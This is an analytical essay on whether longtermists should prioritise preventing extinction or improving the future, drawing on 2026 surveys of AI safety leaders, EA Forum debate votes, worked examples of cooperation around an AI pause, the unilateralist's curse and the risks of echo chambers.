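Hutchinson gives three developments that could justify the shift. First, alignment looks more promising than some people expected, because present systems understand human requests fairly well. So many people now work on alignment that one more may also add less. Second, AI has improved steadily and fairly fast, which may give a small group time to plan a takeover before governments can prevent one. Nobody would have had time to seize control of an AI that became superintelligent within days, and governments could have adapted if progress had taken many decades. Third,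 the US federal government is unusually hostile to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers than people expected. MacAskill adds that an AI takeover would only change who guides civilisation, not end it.

These explanations affect survival odds in different ways:

| Explanation | Chance of avoiding human extinction | Chance of avoiding existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
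| Alignment looks more promising | Higher | Higher |
| More people already work on alignment | Not the point of the argument | Not the point of the argument |
| AI has improved steadily and fairly fast | Probably higher than with a sudden leap | Unclear |
| US government is in a worse state | Little changed | Lower |
| AI would carry civilisation on | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Only the first development is a clear case of better odds leading to a new aim. If progress on alignment raised the chance of survival from 50% to 80%, the remaining risk would fall from 50% to 20%, and a project that multiplies the odds of survival by a small amount would lose about 60% of its value relative to one that improves the future. In the third, someone who now thinks a permanent dictatorship is more likely has become more pessimistic about existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, and is still trying to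 prevent one.

Hutchinson also lists causes that could have changed people's views without giving them better reasons. The upheaval on OpenAI's board made AI companies' pursuit of power more vivid, even to people who could have predicted it. American politics became more divided. As AI safety attracted people who don't think about the very distant future, longtermists had a perhaps unconscious incentive to emphasise dangers that their new allies found plausible. Another commenter suggested that people who care most about extinction had stopped calling themselves longtermists. If 60 out of 100 longtermists work on extinction and 30 of those drop the label, the share working on extinction falls from 60% to 43% without anyone changing their mind.

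Hutchinson now gives somewhat more priority to dangers that wouldn't cause extinction, but worries about deferring to the general mood without fully understanding the reasoning behind it. Many of the people creating that mood may also be deferring to others without fully understanding the reasoning.

### Two surveys and a vote

In MacAskill's small survey at the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security, the 16 people who chose to respond ranked nine areas for a highly capable person who could work on any of them. They put concentrated human power first and misaligned AI second. AI's effects on how people reason and coordinate tied for third with governance after advanced AI.

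*Survey of AI safety leaders* (2026) reports similar results from the larger survey, which had 59 respondents, all attendees. On a scale from −2 for much less effort to +2 for much more, the average was +0.78 for AI-enabled takeovers by humans, +0.51 for better futures and −0.14 for misaligned AI takeover. Of the 59, 43 wanted more work on AI-enabled takeovers by humans. Respondents who expected AI to be able to do over 90% of present jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards less. People with shorter timelines also tended to give higher estimates of risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. The split over misaligned AI therefore can't simply be between optimists and pessimists about survival.

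The questions were about extra effort, so the answers don't show which danger people think is greatest. One commenter also suspected that some respondents had asked for more of everything, while others had assumed a fixed total where more for one area meant less for another.

The vote in the EA Forum's 2025 debate week gives even less guidance. The organisers' wrap-up, *Best of: Existential Choices Week*, shows the final vote only as a picture. Even an average would be hard to interpret, because voters disagreed about what "extinction" meant. Their reasons are more informative. In Tremlett's discussion thread, one voter's entire explanation was a p(doom) of about 0.5% over 20 years, but many others never mentioned the odds. Shlegeris thought improving good futures was probably more important but much harder. Others voted according to whether they valued creating new people or thought the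 future would contain too much suffering.

jackva, in *jackva's Quick takes*, thought the debate was a mistake because few projects clearly serve one aim and not the other, and because weighing extinction against other losses in public puts off potential allies. A contributor to EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* similarly thought that the most promising ways to improve the future also help humanity to have one. But some choices do depend on the answer. Hutchinson's examples are preventing AI-assisted pandemics, which could kill everyone, and preventing people from misusing AI to gain power, which probably wouldn't.

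### A project that suits both estimates

In the debate thread, Alistair Stewart voted 93% of the way towards improving futures in which humanity survives, over preventing extinction. Someone asked how that fitted with his support for PauseAI, a campaign to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. He answered that he wanted a halt mainly to prevent intense suffering, although he thought talking about existential risk was a better way to persuade the public. He therefore supports the same plan as a campaigner who fears extinction, even though their goals differ.

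Ruth and Tom could agree on a similar plan. Suppose an international agreement would delay superintelligence by five years. Both think that researchers would use the time to make AI safer, multiplying the odds of survival by 1.5, and that governments would use it to prepare for a fairer transition, raising *K* by 6%. Backing the agreement would take all the money they could otherwise spend on project S, which helps humanity survive, and project F, which improves the future. The gains below are fractions of the original *K*.

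| | Ruth (5%) | Tom (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from S and F together | 0.007 | 0.052 |
| Gain from the delay | 0.028 | 0.074 |
| of which, from better odds of survival | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| of which, from a better future | 0.004 | 0.058 |
| Lowest chance of success at which to back the delay | 27% | 70% |

Ruth and Tom should both back the agreement if it is likely enough to succeed, Ruth mostly for survival and Tom mostly for a better future. They don't have to agree on humanity's survival odds first. But if the campaign has only a 50% chance of success, Ruth should still join and Tom should go back to F.

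The alliance also depends on how people use the time. If they spend it all on alignment research, Tom gains only 0.016 and would do better with S and F. If they spend it all on political reform, Ruth gains only 0.003 and would also do better with S and F. A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) pointed out that a pause is valuable because of what people do with the extra time, and asked why MIRI wouldn't want to sponsor research on the problems that need solving. Another replied that MIRI still sponsored some.

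A delay can also make things worse. If it gave a more reckless developer the lead and cut the odds of survival by a third, Ruth would lose 0.014 even with the political reforms. Tom would still gain 0.032 because he values the reforms highly, but S and F would be worth more to him. Someone who counts only people now alive may also reject a delay that Ruth and Tom both want, since some of those people will die during it.

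### Splitting and trading work

When no single project suits everyone, people can divide their effort among several. One voter in the debate week compared this to an investor's portfolio. Investors spread their money partly because they dislike risk, but someone who only wants to do as much good as possible would spread effort because the first people to work on a problem usually each achieve more than the thousandth.

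MacAskill estimates that work on concentrated human power gets at most a tenth as much money as AI safety. If each doubling of a field's budget achieves about as much as the previous doubling, the next dollar would make at least ten times as much progress on concentrated power as on AI safety. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is five times as important as concentrated power should therefore still give that dollar to work on concentrated power. That person could have voted with the majority at the summit without becoming any more optimistic about alignment.

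People should also consider what they are good at. Imagine that Ruth has contacts in government and could finish F in the time she would need for half of S, while Tom is an engineer who could finish S in the time he would need for half of F. If each works on the project they prefer, half of each gets done. If they swap, Ruth campaigns for a future she doubts humanity will reach and Tom works on a danger he thinks humanity will probably avoid, but they finish both projects, and each expects roughly twice as much benefit.

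The swap requires trust. Ruth might fear that Tom will lose interest in a project he thinks achieves little. Larger groups also have trouble finding such trades, because each member would have to know what the others could do and how much they cared. A contributor to the debate week wanted someone to build an AI tool that finds bargains for groups, giving everyone as much as possible of what matters most to them. People would still have to report their preferences honestly, which they may not do if exaggerating gets them a better deal.

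People who disagree about the odds should compare their evidence before trading. Ruth and Tom have the same values, so if either could show that the other had made a mistake, they might not need a bargain.

### Drastic action by a few

Some members of a community may prefer to act alone, and the most pessimistic have the most reason to gamble. Suppose a scheme has a 50% chance of tripling humanity's odds of survival and a 50% chance of destroying humanity. It would raise the chance of survival from 5% to 6.8% by Ruth's estimate, but lower it from 95% to 49% by Tom's. If Ruth is "playing to her outs", she may go ahead, and Tom will bear the consequences of her acting on her estimate.

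The danger grows with the number of people who could act. Suppose ten groups independently consider a scheme that would do harm, and each has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it would help. If any group can carry it out alone, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. Bostrom and others call this the unilateralist's curse. If six of the ten had to approve first, the chance would fall to about one in 7,000. Requiring all ten to approve would be too strict. Even if each group had a 90% chance of recognising a good scheme, at least one would block it 65% of the time.

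Those figures assume that the groups make mistakes independently. Ten groups whose members read the same essays may all make the same mistake, so a vote within the community protects outsiders less than the figures suggest. Simple moral rules help because they don't depend on anyone's estimate. One voter in the debate week thought the far future would probably be worse than nothing, and someone asked why he didn't try to make extinction more likely. He replied that this would be hard without breaking rules such as those against lying and killing people. If Ruth follows those rules too, Tom has much less to fear from her pessimism.

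Stopping dangerous work is a different kind of unilateral action. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz defends people who call on AI developers to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). By his account, Alexander supports a global pause but objects to people who campaign mainly or only for SURA. Mowshowitz argues that building something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself, and that people who resign from the leading companies and raise the alarm make a difference. He also thinks the two strategies are more similar in practice than they look.

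A researcher who resigns doesn't expose anyone else to a gamble like Ruth's, and can go back if resigning was a mistake, so the usual case for restraint is much weaker. Resignations are still a problem if only the most careful people leave and less careful ones replace them. Agreement among companies would avoid that, and MIRI notes that AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees have called for a possible slowdown across the industry.

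### The danger of too much agreement

A shared aim makes cooperation easier, but people may adopt it because their friends have. A commenter on the summit survey called the process an echo chamber in which organisers invite people partly because they share a set of ideas, ask them to read memos by central figures who promote an idea, survey them, and then report that leading thinkers agree. The commenter guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos got the most attention, that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos, and that the survey found a wide range of views. The organiser agreed that the effect was real but thought the commenter had exaggerated it.

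Deference can waste a large group's knowledge. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about which of two dangers deserves more work. If they judge independently, the majority has about a 98% chance of being right. If they all follow the majority view of three equally reliable writers, that chance falls to about 65%, even though a survey would show complete agreement.

A community with a common aim can also end up pursuing too few plans. Suppose it could put all its resources into one plan with a 20% chance of averting a catastrophe, or divide them among five unrelated plans with a 10% chance each. The chance that at least one of the five works is 41%, so dividing the resources is better even though it halves each plan's chance of success.

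Having a variety of plans is less useful when the plans interfere with each other. If one group spends a million dollars lobbying for a law to slow AI down and another spends a million lobbying against it so that a careful company can stay ahead, the two campaigns may cancel out. Both groups would do better to drop their campaigns and spend the two million on something they both support, such as detecting dangerous behaviour in AI systems. They can discover what they both support only by talking, but talking can also lead people to copy one another's views. A simple precaution is for everyone to write down their own estimates and priorities before reading anybody else's.
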